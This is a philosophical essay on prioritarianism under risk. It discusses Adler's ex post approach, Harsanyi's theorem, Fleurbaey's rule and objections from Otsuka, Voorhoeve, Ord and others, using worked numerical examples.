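Adler and Sanchirico think overriding what everyone would choose is less alarming than it sounds. Each person is looking after their own well-being, while the planner also considers how well-being is distributed, so naturally they sometimes disagree.

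One of their legal applications, which draws on work by Daniel Markovits, concerns epidemics. Mass vaccination imposes a small burden of time and discomfort on everyone. Quarantine places no burden on most people, but the few who fall ill suffer both the disease and the confinement. If everyone is equally exposed and quarantine has the lower expected burden, it gives each person the better prospect. An ex post policymaker may still choose vaccination, because under quarantine a few people are certain to end up much worse off than the rest.

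Two responses to the article appeared in the same law review's online companion. *Welfare-Based Ex Post Egalitarianism* describes the article's position as holding that a policy is better the more equality it can be expected to produce. This description fits the article's broad notion of equity better than it fits prioritarianism. Nussim, in *A Policymaker's Guide to Welfarism* (2007), accepts the ex post standard but argues that most officials should ignore it. He thinks they should choose policies by expected well-being, even by the utilitarian sum, and leave compensating the losers to the tax system, because that system already exists and can do it more cheaply.

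Nussim adds that officials who each judge a single policy can collectively make mistakes. In his example, the numbers are the amounts each policy gives to two people.

| State | Policy I | Policy II | Policy III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 300) | (300, 100) | (150, 150) |
| B | (500, 200) | (200, 500) | (300, 300) |

One official chooses between policies I and III, and another between II and III. If the officials dislike inequality enough (a γ of 2 is sufficient), both choose III, and each person gets 300 in state A or 600 in state B. Policies I and II together would have given each person 400 in state A or 700 in state B. This is a strong practical objection to judging the fairness of policies one by one, but not to the ex post standard itself, because an ex post planner who could see both choices would pick I and II.

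### Deciding as one would with full information

In *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, Adler applies the ex post approach to prioritarianism. In a draft of the book, titled *Well-Being and Equity*, he combines a prioritarian ranking of outcomes with expected utility theory and rejects both ex ante Pareto and an ex ante version of Pigou-Dalton, which would favor evening out people's expectations. According to Voorhoeve, Adler defends this position in the published book by appealing to a principle of rationality: if you know you would prefer an option whatever full information revealed, you should choose it now.

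The principle applies to Carlie and Dave. If the planner learned which state was actual, she would prefer 46 each to the alternative, whether that was (80, 20) or (20, 80). She already knows this, so waiting for the information could not change her mind. In a larger-scale example from Fleurbaey, climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse. The resulting distribution will be much worse either way, but if nobody's expected well-being falls, the ex ante approach counts the change as harmless.

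Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, explain why the unanimous preference for the gamble carries so little weight. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both considerably impaired (a well-being of 0.8). A second would give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other severely impaired (0.65), with each child equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. Each child's expected well-being under the second medicine is 0.825, so guardians who knew only the odds would both choose it.

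Guardians who knew which child was going to be severely impaired would disagree. Teresa would side with that child, because she cares enough about the worse off to prefer (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 0.65), as a prioritarian with a γ of 2 would. The uninformed guardians agree only because neither knows which child it is. Nobody would think their agreement mattered if Teresa could easily look up the answer and declined to.

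Real decisions can have a similar structure. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because the expected harms for each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not treat this as a pure test, since each woman could still decide for herself.

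The argument is convincing against the ex ante rule but not against utilitarianism. A utilitarian would rank (1, 0.65) above (0.8, 0.8) with full information, and so can consistently choose the second medicine. The argument also applies only when one option would be better in every state. If the gamble instead left Carlie and Dave both at 80 or both at 20, someone with full information would prefer the gamble in one state and the certain 46 in the other. Ex post prioritarianism still scores the gamble at 13.42 and ranks it below the certain 46, although no outcome contains any inequality. Fleurbaey's rule scores the gamble at 50 and ranks it above the certain 46.

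Voorhoeve notes that Adler finds ex ante Pareto attractive in shared-fate cases and so expresses sympathy for Fleurbaey's rule. Voorhoeve doubts, however, that Adler can consistently adopt this rule. Adler's 2012 position was therefore less settled than his general defense of the ex post approach suggests.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The utilitarian objection goes back to John Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem of 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person's good and the overall good both conform to expected utility theory, and that the overall ranking satisfies ex ante Pareto. He proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities, where a person's utilities are numbers whose expected value represents how good prospects are for that person. Anonymity makes the weights equal. If the Bernoulli premise is true, these utilities measure well-being, and the result is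 utilitarianism.

Broome based a defense of utilitarianism on this in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His counterpart of ex ante Pareto is the principle of personal good. Under this principle, two alternatives are equally good if they are equally good for each person, and one is better than the other if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A utilitarian can accept both the principle and expected utility theory, but a prioritarian has to give up one of them.

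Adler replies, in the encyclopedia entry with Holtug, that anyone who cares about distribution must accept this consequence. Every ranking that satisfies Pigou-Dalton violates either state dominance or ex ante Pareto, so egalitarians are no better placed here than prioritarians. The reply doesn't answer Broome, who can treat the conflict as a reason to reject Pigou-Dalton. The claims model would let him do so by holding that equal gains ground equal claims. The choice between Pigou-Dalton and ex ante Pareto depends on whether one is more confident that (8, 3) is better than (9, 2) or that ex ante Pareto is true.

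Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasize that the theorem doesn't extend well from settings with given probabilities to the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which probabilities come from people's own beliefs. Suppose a policy will give two people either 900 units each or nothing, and the alternative gives each of them 400 for certain. If both think the good outcome very likely and the planner thinks it very unlikely, even a utilitarian planner will overrule them. But Carlie and Dave agree with the planner about the odds, so this limit doesn't help prioritarians in that case.

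Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive a sum of utilities from weaker assumptions. For society, they assume statewise dominance instead of expected utility theory. For individuals, they assume only stochastic dominance, which means roughly that a prospect is better for someone if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of well-being and a higher chance of reaching some.

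Ex post prioritarianism satisfies both dominance conditions, since g always increases with well-being. Fleurbaey's rule has trouble satisfying the individual one. The shared-fate gamble gives Carlie and Dave each the same chances as the original gamble, yet the rule scores the shared-fate gamble at 50 and the original at 45. A prioritarian who gives up ex ante Pareto can therefore keep a weaker form of respect for individual prospects, but only with the ex post rule.

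### If expected well-being is the wrong measure

All of these conflicts assume the Bernoulli premise. Suppose instead that the value of a prospect for Carlie depends on the expected value of h(w), where h is a concave function, so that possible losses count for more than equal possible gains. If h is the square root, an even chance of 80 or 20 is only as good for her as a certain 45. The certain 46 is then better for both people, and ex post prioritarianism, with the same square root as g, ranks it higher, as ex ante Pareto requires.

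When h and g are the same function, ex post prioritarianism satisfies all four axioms in the table. Utilitarianism instead violates ex ante Pareto, because it prefers the gamble's total of 100 to a total of 92. If h and g differ, both views violate it. Suppose the gamble is as good for each person as a certain 48. Ex post prioritarianism with the square root still chooses a certain 46 over the gamble, which is worse for both people. Utilitarianism chooses the gamble over a certain 49, which would be better for both.

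Without the premise, Harsanyi's theorem yields a sum of h(w), so it can even become an argument for prioritarianism. This argument would guarantee that the two functions match, but it would also change what priority is, because the extra weight would come from how risk bears on each person's own good. Adler instead derives the extra weight from the strength of competing claims, and his claims model does not require the two functions to match.

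Adler also has his own reasons to keep the premise. His 2012 measure of well-being uses rational preferences over lotteries of lives, which determine both the size of a gain and its value in a gamble. In the draft he considers the objection that a person could be cautious about well-being itself, as people are about money. He replies that intuitions about this are weak and that the other ways of measuring gains are worse. For instance, asking people directly whether one gain in well-being is larger than another relies on a judgment that has no clear connection to any choice.

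In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* (2015), Otsuka argues that measuring benefits by a person's rational, self-interested preferences between gambles undermines prioritarianism, because those preferences already reflect how much a benefit would matter to her if she were badly off. Parfit imagined a climber whose pain from a freezing wind is outweighed by the view from the summit, and he thought we would have more reason to relieve the same pain in someone whose life was going badly. Otsuka agrees that the pain may matter more in the worse life. But the sufferer's own preferences can reflect this difference. When they do, relieving the pain already counts as a larger benefit, and adding priority counts the same consideration twice.

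A prioritarian could look for another measure that doesn't involve gambles. Health economists, for example, sometimes ask how many years in good health people would accept in place of a longer period of illness. Otsuka objects that the standard version of this method assumes each extra year is worth the same, and that the usual correction brings gambles back in. A prioritarian could also say that preferences between gambles measure only how strongly someone wants a thing. Otsuka thinks Parfit cannot say this, because Parfit ties what is best for a person to what she has most self-interested reason to want.

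The double-counting charge is less effective against Adler's central case than it first appears. Arthur's and Bob's preferences about their own prospects might settle how much each of them gains, but they can't settle whether Bob's claim is stronger when the gains are equal. Otsuka himself accepts priority for the worse off when people's claims compete. He objects to applying g to the possible futures of one person, as the ex post rule does.

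### Factualism and Adler's later position

Holtug avoids choosing among the three rules by adopting factualism, the view that the better choice is the one that will in fact lead to the better outcome. The certain 46 is the better choice for Carlie and Dave because it leads to the better outcome in every state. Ex ante Pareto loses its appeal on this view, since how well each person's life goes is what ultimately matters for them, and expected well-being is only an estimate of that.

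Factualism is hard to apply when nobody knows the facts. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor must choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor complaint. One will partly relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill, but she can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the first drug, even though it is certain not to have the best outcome. Factualists can say that she would prescribe it if she followed a good decision procedure, and Holtug allows that the procedure might sometimes be to maximize expected prioritarian value. But a policymaker who needs such a procedure still faces most of the original problem of whether to apply priority to outcomes or to expectations.

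Adler's own position has become less clear. The 2006 article argued only that a ranking should be applied ex post if it is equity-regarding. It also noted that prioritarian rankings, unlike rank-weighted ones, can violate ex ante Pareto even when everyone would be equally well off in every outcome. By 2012 Adler was defending ex post prioritarianism itself, with some sympathy for Fleurbaey's alternative. The 2025 encyclopedia entry relies on his 2022 work for formal statements of the three rules and on his 2019 book, *Measuring Social Welfare*, for details of the conflict between the axioms. It recommends none of the rules and says only that the case for the ex post rule would be stronger without the Bernoulli premise.

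That restraint is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because encyclopedia entries usually survey a debate and his co-author favors factualism. The fairest description is that Adler defended the ex post rule in 2012 and has since set out its drawbacks without clearly retracting his defense.

The choice matters for Adler's later work on health and safety, including *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, which deals with the social value of reducing risks to life. Suppose a person's lifetime well-being will be 64 if she survives the year and 16 if she dies, and a policy would cut her risk of death by one in a thousand. If priority is applied by taking the square root of well-being, the policy is worth 0.004 under ex post prioritarianism, whatever her initial risk. Under ex ante prioritarianism, it is worth about 0.003 if she was almost certain to survive and about 0.0038 if her chance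 of survival was one in two.

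## Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objections and the replies

Otsuka's double-counting charge is part of a wider dispute over whether priority applies at all to choices that affect only one person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) raised two objections to prioritarianism in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. Both philosophers are egalitarians who would favor Bob over Arthur, but they deny that the same reasoning applies to two possible futures of one person.

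### Anandi's treatment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a simple version of their example. Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and needs treatment before anyone can tell which. Treatment A works better against the severe impairment and treatment B against the slight one.

| Treatment | If severe | If slight | Expected well-being | Expected square root |
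|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

Treatment B gives Anandi higher expected well-being, so on the Bernoulli premise it is better for her, and nobody else is affected. The prudential objection is that ex post prioritarianism with the square root still ranks A higher. A doctor who chose B could defend the choice to Anandi however things turned out, because it was the best the doctor could do for her with the information available. To defend A, the doctor would have to appeal to some value beyond what is good for her.

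The original example drew on surveys in which people tended to be indifferent between a treatment that would improve a very severe impairment to a severe one and a treatment that would cure a slight impairment. If their indifference shows that the two treatments are equally good for a patient who might develop either impairment, a stranger choosing for her has no reason to prefer the first. A prioritarian stranger would still have to prefer the first treatment.

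The second objection concerns competing claims. Suppose it is certain that Bernard will develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. One treatment would raise Bernard from 2 to 4, and the other would raise Chimwala from 7 to 10. The possible outcomes are again (4, 7) and (2, 10). Whatever g is, the ex post rule favors treating Bernard exactly when it favors treatment A for Anandi. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this ignores a moral difference. Anandi's risk of ending up at 2 comes with her own chance of reaching 10, whereas leaving Bernard at 2 would benefit only Chimwala.

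Someone can accept this second objection without the first. They might think that a little extra caution on Anandi's behalf is justified, but that the case for helping the worse off is stronger when the two futures belong to different people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve make this point explicitly in their 2018 chapter *Equality versus Priority*.

The prudential objection doesn't apply to the ex ante rule, which always ranks a single person's prospects by their expected well-being. It doesn't apply to Holtug's factualism either, because a factualist would treat the impairment that Anandi will in fact develop, as would someone concerned only with how her life actually goes. The equally-distributed-equivalent rule, which the encyclopedia entry says also avoids the objection, does so only if Anandi is the whole population. If there is also a bystander whose well-being will be 100 whatever happens, the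 rule with the square root ranks A above B, by 37.99 to 37.94.

The competing claims objection applies fully to the ex post rule but only partly to the ex ante rule. The ex ante rule distinguishes Anandi's case from Bernard and Chimwala's, but it doesn't account for conflicts that appear only once the uncertainty is resolved, as in Carlie and Dave's gamble.

### Arthur's gamble

In his review of Adler's 2012 book, Voorhoeve directs these objections at the claims model itself. He compares three options across two equally likely states. In options c and d, Arthur may lose an amount λ, which is less than 0.2 (0.19 in the table).

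| Option | State 1: Arthur, Bob | State 2: Arthur, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| c | 1, 0.8 | 0.61, 0.8 |
| d | 0.8, 1 | 0.61, 0.8 |

In the choice between a and c, Bob is at 0.8 whatever happens, so only Arthur has a claim, and c raises his expected well-being from 0.8 to 0.805. If one considers what can be said for each option from each person's standpoint, the natural conclusion is that c is better. But Adler's rule with the square root gives 1.789 to a and 1.785 to c, so it ranks c below a. His full-information argument can't support this ranking, because c has the better outcome in state 1 and a has the better outcome in state 2.

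Option d gives Bob the possible gain and leaves Arthur with only the possible loss. Arthur also ends up worse off than Bob in both states. Voorhoeve thinks that for some values of λ it would be permissible to choose c over a but wrong to choose d over a. This is inconsistent with the ex post rule, which gives c and d the same score for every λ.

The equally-distributed-equivalent rule, for which Adler has expressed sympathy, also ranks c below a, scoring c at 0.7995 and a at 0.8. Voorhoeve argues that Adler could not consistently adopt this rule anyway. It follows people's expectations when everyone shares the same fate, but departs from them in option c because Arthur and Bob end up at different levels. An egalitarian could justify the departure by saying that this inequality is bad and counts against c. But Adler denies that inequality is unfair in itself, and Bob, whose claim is null,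 has no complaint against c. Adler therefore has no ground for respecting expectations in the first kind of case and overriding them in the second.

Voorhoeve also sees a tension with Adler's reason for applying priority to whole lives, which was that a person's later gain can make up for an earlier loss. Voorhoeve thinks the unity of a person's life matters in the same way under risk. Arthur's risk of falling to 0.61 comes with a chance of rising to 1, and a rule that gives extra weight to the fall treats his two possible futures as if they belonged to different people.

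The analogy is imperfect because a later gain does arrive, whereas in state 2 Arthur is left at 0.61 and gets nothing from having had a chance of reaching 1. A prioritarian could accept compensation across time and reject it across possibilities. But the Bernoulli premise already lets a possible gain offset a possible loss when we judge what is good for Arthur. Adler needs a further reason to discount the gain when judging what is good overall, and that reason cannot come from another person's claim.

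Voorhoeve's demand that we distinguish c from d is hard to satisfy. In each state, the two options contain the same pair of levels, so by Anonymity their outcomes are equally good. Suppose we give Arthur an extra 0.001 in both states of d. State dominance then ranks the improved d above c, so by transitivity anyone who ranks c above a must also rank the improved d above a. But an extra 0.001 can hardly justify gambling with Arthur's well-being for Bob's benefit. A ranking that favors c over a and a over d must therefore violate state dominance.

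The ex ante rule, for example, scores c at 1.7916, a at 1.7889 and d at 1.7883 when it uses the square root. This is the order Voorhoeve wants, but the rule violates state dominance in Carlie and Dave's case. Voorhoeve could reply that he is talking about which choices are permissible, and that this may depend on what else is available. Adler can't easily say the same, because he needs a ranking of policies. He has a good reason to treat c and d alike, but it gives him no reason to reject c.

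### Limiting priority to conflicts

One reply is that prioritarianism is a principle for resolving conflicts between people, and so doesn't apply to Anandi's case. The philosopher Andrew Williams proposed this in 2012, and Adler and Holtug offered it as a reply in a 2019 article, *Prioritarianism: A response to critics*. The restriction makes no difference among outcomes that are certain, because if people's interests don't conflict, the Pareto principle already settles which outcome is better.

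Whether the restriction helps with option c depends on what counts as a conflict. If it exempts only cases in which a single person exists, priority still applies because Bob exists too, and c still loses. If priority applies only when claims compete, it doesn't apply to c, since Bob has no claim either way. Option c then wins because it is better for Arthur, and d loses because Arthur's and Bob's claims compete, which matches Voorhoeve's verdicts on both options.

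They also have the problem described above. The restricted view, applied to one pair of options at a time, ranks c above a and a above the improved d. But the choice between the improved d and c involves competing claims, so the ex post rule applies and ranks the improved d above c. These three verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking can contain all of them.

The restriction is also very sensitive to small stakes. Suppose c would leave Bob 0.0001 worse off. Arthur and Bob now have competing claims, so priority applies to the whole choice, including the balance between Arthur's own two futures, and c comes out worse. It is hard to believe that Bob's tiny interest should make so much difference to whether Arthur may have his gamble. A defender could phase priority in gradually as the conflict becomes more serious, but would have to explain how.

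Otsuka and Voorhoeve call Williams's view promising and say that it handles all the cases in their chapter. They note that it violates Separability, because the moral importance of a gain to one person depends on whether anyone else's claim competes with it, but they don't treat this as an objection. They say only that their egalitarianism is superior to prioritarian views that respect Separability. Their Separability condition is broader than Adler's axiom, which only excludes the influence of people whom a choice doesn't affect. For Adler, the cycle is the more serious problem, because his approach depends on ranking options.

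It is also unclear what should guide one-person cases if priority doesn't. According to Lange's *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?* (2016), Williams allows that Anandi may have a claim to the treatment with the higher expectation, but regards that claim as prudential, not moral. But a public health agency choosing for Anandi needs its moral standard to cover her case too.

### Claims that ignore other people's levels

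Prioritarians can also reply that they already take competing claims into account. On Adler's model, Bernard's claim is stronger than Chimwala's because he would gain from a lower level, even though she would gain more. Adler weighs the two claims against each other and denies only that the strength of either depends on the other person's level. This answers the complaint that prioritarians ignore claims. It doesn't explain why the same weights should apply to Anandi, who has no rival, so prioritarians also need the restriction to conflicts.

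The remaining disagreement is whether the strength of a person's claim depends on their absolute level or on their level relative to the people they compete with. Lange tests the restricted view with a case about twins. A parent will have either Anne and Betty or Chloe and Daisy, with equal probability, and must choose now where the family will live. Moving to the coast would raise Anne from 0.5 to 0.7 if she is born, and moving to the countryside would do the same for Chloe. Betty would be at 0.2 and Daisy at 1 in either place. Lange thinks the parent should choose the countryside, because Chloe would be worse off than her twin, while Anne would be better off than hers.

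Restricted prioritarianism is indifferent, since Anne and Chloe would gain the same amount starting from the same level. A prioritarian should be content with that, because Betty and Daisy have nothing at stake and Separability was meant to rule out letting their levels decide the matter. Lange concedes that the original competing claims view has the same problem, because it compares people only with those whose interests conflict with theirs, and proposes modifying the view.

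### Parfit's mixed view

In 2012, Parfit responded to Otsuka and Voorhoeve with a mixed view that gives priority both to people with low expected well-being and to people who end up badly off. This view can favor c over a while rejecting d, because Arthur's expectation is higher in c. It can also give priority to whoever turns out worse off in a gamble like Carlie and Dave's. Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider it better than either the ex ante or the ex post rule alone.

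Parfit left open how to balance the two elements. If we take a weighted average of the ex ante and ex post scores, using the square root for both, c beats a with λ at 0.19 only if the ex ante score has at least about 58 percent of the weight. But with any weight above about 20 percent, Carlie and Dave's gamble beats the certain 46, though its outcome is worse in both states. A mixture that favors Arthur's gamble therefore lacks the advantage that is Adler's main reason for preferring the ex post rule.

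Otsuka and Voorhoeve's own objection uses two pairs of children. Each child has an even chance of becoming disabled, and the family can move to the city or the suburb. A healthy child would have a well-being of 60 in the city and 70 in the suburb, and a disabled child 39 in the city and 30 in the suburb. Each child's expected well-being is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb. In the first pair, Frank and Gwyneth, exactly one child will become disabled. In the second, Helen and Isaac, either both children will or neither will.

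Otsuka and Voorhoeve think there is more reason to choose the city for Frank and Gwyneth than for Helen and Isaac, because either Frank or Gwyneth will be worse off than the other and will have a competing claim, while Helen and Isaac's interests never conflict. The mixed view treats the two cases alike, since the children's expectations and the expected sum of transformed well-being are the same in both. This is a strong objection for someone who already shares the competing claims view, but a prioritarian who thinks that only absolute levels matter can accept the result.

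### Accepting the verdict about Anandi

Some prioritarians accept that treatment A is better. Holtug imagines a child, Friedrich, who might have a bad life or a good one and would receive the same 5-unit benefit in either. Holtug finds it plausible that the benefit matters more morally in the bad life, although both lives are Friedrich's. Otsuka and Voorhoeve list several other philosophers who dissent from their verdict, including Porter in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012).

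I think the Friedrich example gives prioritarians less support than they need. It involves no trade-off, so one can agree that the benefit is more urgent in the bad life without agreeing that someone should choose against Friedrich's expected interest to secure it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys in which people gave much more weight to the worst off when trading off gains between people than within one life, though Greg Bognar has disputed that reading of the evidence.

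Accepting the verdict also strengthens Segall's point about levelling down, since treatment A is worse in expectation for the only person it affects. Segall still thinks prioritarianism survives Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection, though it becomes less opposed to equality as a result.

Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence*, agree that one-person and two-person cases differ, and explain the difference by autonomy. If Anandi would choose B, respect for her autonomy is a reason to give it to her. No similar reason could justify making Bernard bear a loss to benefit Chimwala. Otsuka and Voorhoeve can avoid this reply only by supposing that the person choosing for Anandi knows nothing about Anandi's attitudes. Agmon and Hitchens argue that this supposition commits Otsuka and Voorhoeve to controversial assumptions, including that welfare consists of a list of objective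 goods.

Autonomy probably explains part of the intuition. But B seems just as appropriate if Anandi is an infant with no view of her own, and autonomy is a less convincing explanation in that case. The reply also suits a pluralist better than Adler, who would have to add autonomy to his theory as a separate value because his rankings depend only on well-being.

Another response is that egalitarians also override people's expected well-being. Otsuka and Voorhoeve choose the city for Frank and Gwyneth, although both children have higher expected well-being in the suburb. They therefore can't treat ex ante Pareto as a general constraint. But their objection doesn't require it, because they defend following expected well-being only where nobody's interests conflict. An egalitarian can do that whenever only one person exists.

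Option c is harder for them to handle, because Bob exists. They acknowledge that a concern for equality in final outcomes can't distinguish cases like c and d, and add a concern for equality in expectations. On a simple version, which averages the equally-distributed equivalent of people's expectations with the score from Fleurbaey's rule, c gets 0.801, a gets 0.8 and d gets 0.7995. The same formula gives Carlie and Dave's gamble 47.5, which is higher than the certain 46, so this egalitarian solution also violates state dominance.

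### Ord's counterexample

In 2015 the philosopher Toby Ord presented a case with two options. Under the first, two people will either both be at 4 or both be at 100, with equal probability. Under the second, one will be at 36 and the other at 49 for certain. With the square root, the scores are as follows.

| Rule | Both at 4 or both at 100 | 36 and 49 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post prioritarianism | 12 | 13 |
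| Ex ante prioritarianism | 14.42 | 13 |
| Equally-distributed-equivalent | 52 | 42.25 |

The gamble gives each person an expected well-being of 52 and guarantees equality. Ex post prioritarianism ranks the unequal option higher, even though that option gives each person lower expected well-being and so lowers the total. Ord regards this as worse than an ordinary violation of ex ante Pareto, because many people became prioritarians to explain their preference for more equal distributions.

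Adler and Holtug replied that prioritarians place no intrinsic weight on inequality, so it isn't clear why Ord's case should trouble them more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, finds this unconvincing because utilitarians could likewise dismiss complaints about unequal distributions by saying that they place no weight on distribution. Alexandrie's objection seems right, although utilitarians and prioritarians may both be willing, on reflection, to accept the counterexamples to their views.

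Alexandrie responds by changing the rule for risk. The ex post rule uses g both to give priority among people and to discourage risk, and Ord's case depends on the second use. Fleurbaey's rule ranks outcomes the same way when there is no risk, but it is neutral about risks that everyone shares. Alexandrie proves that this rule never ranks a guaranteed unequal outcome above a guaranteed equal one that gives everyone the same, higher expectation. Ord's case is therefore an objection to ex post prioritarianism, not to the prioritarian ranking of outcomes.

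To make this change, prioritarians would have to give up the principle that two prospects are equally good whenever each person has the same chance of every level of well-being under both. David McCarthy makes that principle part of his definition of prioritarianism, but Alexandrie thinks a prioritarian can do without it. Adler faces the additional difficulty that Fleurbaey's rule still rejects option c.
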